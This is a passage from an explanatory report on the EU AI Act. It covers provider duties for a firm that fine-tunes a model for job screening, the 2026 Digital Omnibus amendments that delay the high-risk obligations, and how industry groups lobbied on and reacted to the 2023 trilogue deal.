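The firm sells the result as a tool for screening job applicants. Because it has developed an AI system for a high-risk use and put it on the market under its own name, it has the full duties of a high-risk provider. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuners from integrators, who build models into products. The firm is both, but almost all its duties come from being an integrator. These duties include meeting quality standards for data. The firm can check the billion tokens it chose, but for the 15 trillion the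 developer used before that, it depends on the public summary and whatever else the developer will share. Giving the tool away under an open licence would not remove these duties, because the exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

If the company had trained the same model on 24 trillion tokens, the total would be just over the 10^25 threshold, though the model might be only slightly more capable. The company would have to notify the Commission. Unless it successfully contested the label, it would also lose its open-source exemption and have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

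### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment mainly delayed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start applying in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the earlier date covers AI used in employment, so the firm in the example has until December 2027. The EU delayed the duties because the technical standards that companies need were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would check their work.

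The amendments also let small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked companies run simpler quality management systems, which previously only microenterprises could do. Small firms could already provide simplified technical documentation, and the amendments extended that option to somewhat larger companies.

The chapter on models hardly changed. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of binding EU decision. Instead, it publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The 10^25 threshold, the duties on providers and the open-source exemption for models stayed the same.

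Changes elsewhere in the Act matter more to businesses that build on other companies' AI. If a firm turns an existing system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider, and the original provider has to help it. That help now expressly includes documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can still avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which is close to what the 15 associations wanted in September 2023. The reworded Article 25(4) names suppliers of AI models, and authorities can now fine companies that ignore either that article's obligation or the original provider's duty to help.

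The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI, also gained power over many systems that a company builds on its own model. For example, it would usually oversee Google's chatbot, while a national authority would usually still oversee a small firm's application built on Google's model.

The wording of the exemption for open-source systems did not change, but it covers slightly less because the list of banned practices grew. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Open-source developers are not exempt, although the European Union accepts that what counts as a reasonable correction may depend on how a developer released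 the system.

It is unclear whether the Developers Alliance took part in the debates over the code of practice, the guidelines or these amendments.

### Who else wanted these changes, and how they received the deal

Other groups had also asked for most of what the Developers Alliance got. On 23 November 2023, four days before the joint statement, some thirty digital industry organisations wrote to the negotiators. According to Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023), they asked for information sharing and compliance support along the value chain, and argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which disagreed with much of the industry, also wanted model makers to take on their share of the duties. Because both sides supported the information duty, its inclusion in the law is poor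 evidence of any one group's influence.

The stricter tier has a different origin. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, describes it as a proposal of the Parliament and the Spanish presidency, which France, Germany and Italy resisted. The German AI Association (2023) noted in a statement on 30 November that the Commission had put forward a compromise between the two camps. The final law combines the Parliament's binding duties on all models and its stricter tier with codes of practice of the kind the three governments favoured. Those governments could have blocked the law if enough others had joined them, so their demands carried more weight than any trade association's letter.

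Two of the Alliance's co-signatories were unhappy with the December deal. CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) that negotiators had put speed ahead of good legislation, though it welcomed the chance for developers to show that a system is not high-risk. DOT Europe (2023) was "disappointed by the significant departure" from the risk-based approach. DIGITALEUROPE made the same complaint more bluntly in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), blaming a last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models.

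Other industry groups were more positive. The German AI Association's *EU AI Act* (2023) welcomed the prospect of legal certainty. In MLex's *European Tech Alliance voices support for EU AI Act trilogue agreement* (2023), the European Tech Alliance praised the negotiators for avoiding "overly burdensome rules". Svenja Hahn, a liberal member of the Parliament who worked on the law, said the negotiators had prevented "massive overregulation", according to Reuters' *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023).

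All of them were reacting to a provisional deal whose details were still unsettled. CCIA Europe wanted "strong improvements" in the weeks of technical drafting ahead, so it had a reason to sound dissatisfied. Outside industry, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, called the agreement "extremely important" but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source. The Developers Alliance has no known public reaction to the deal.
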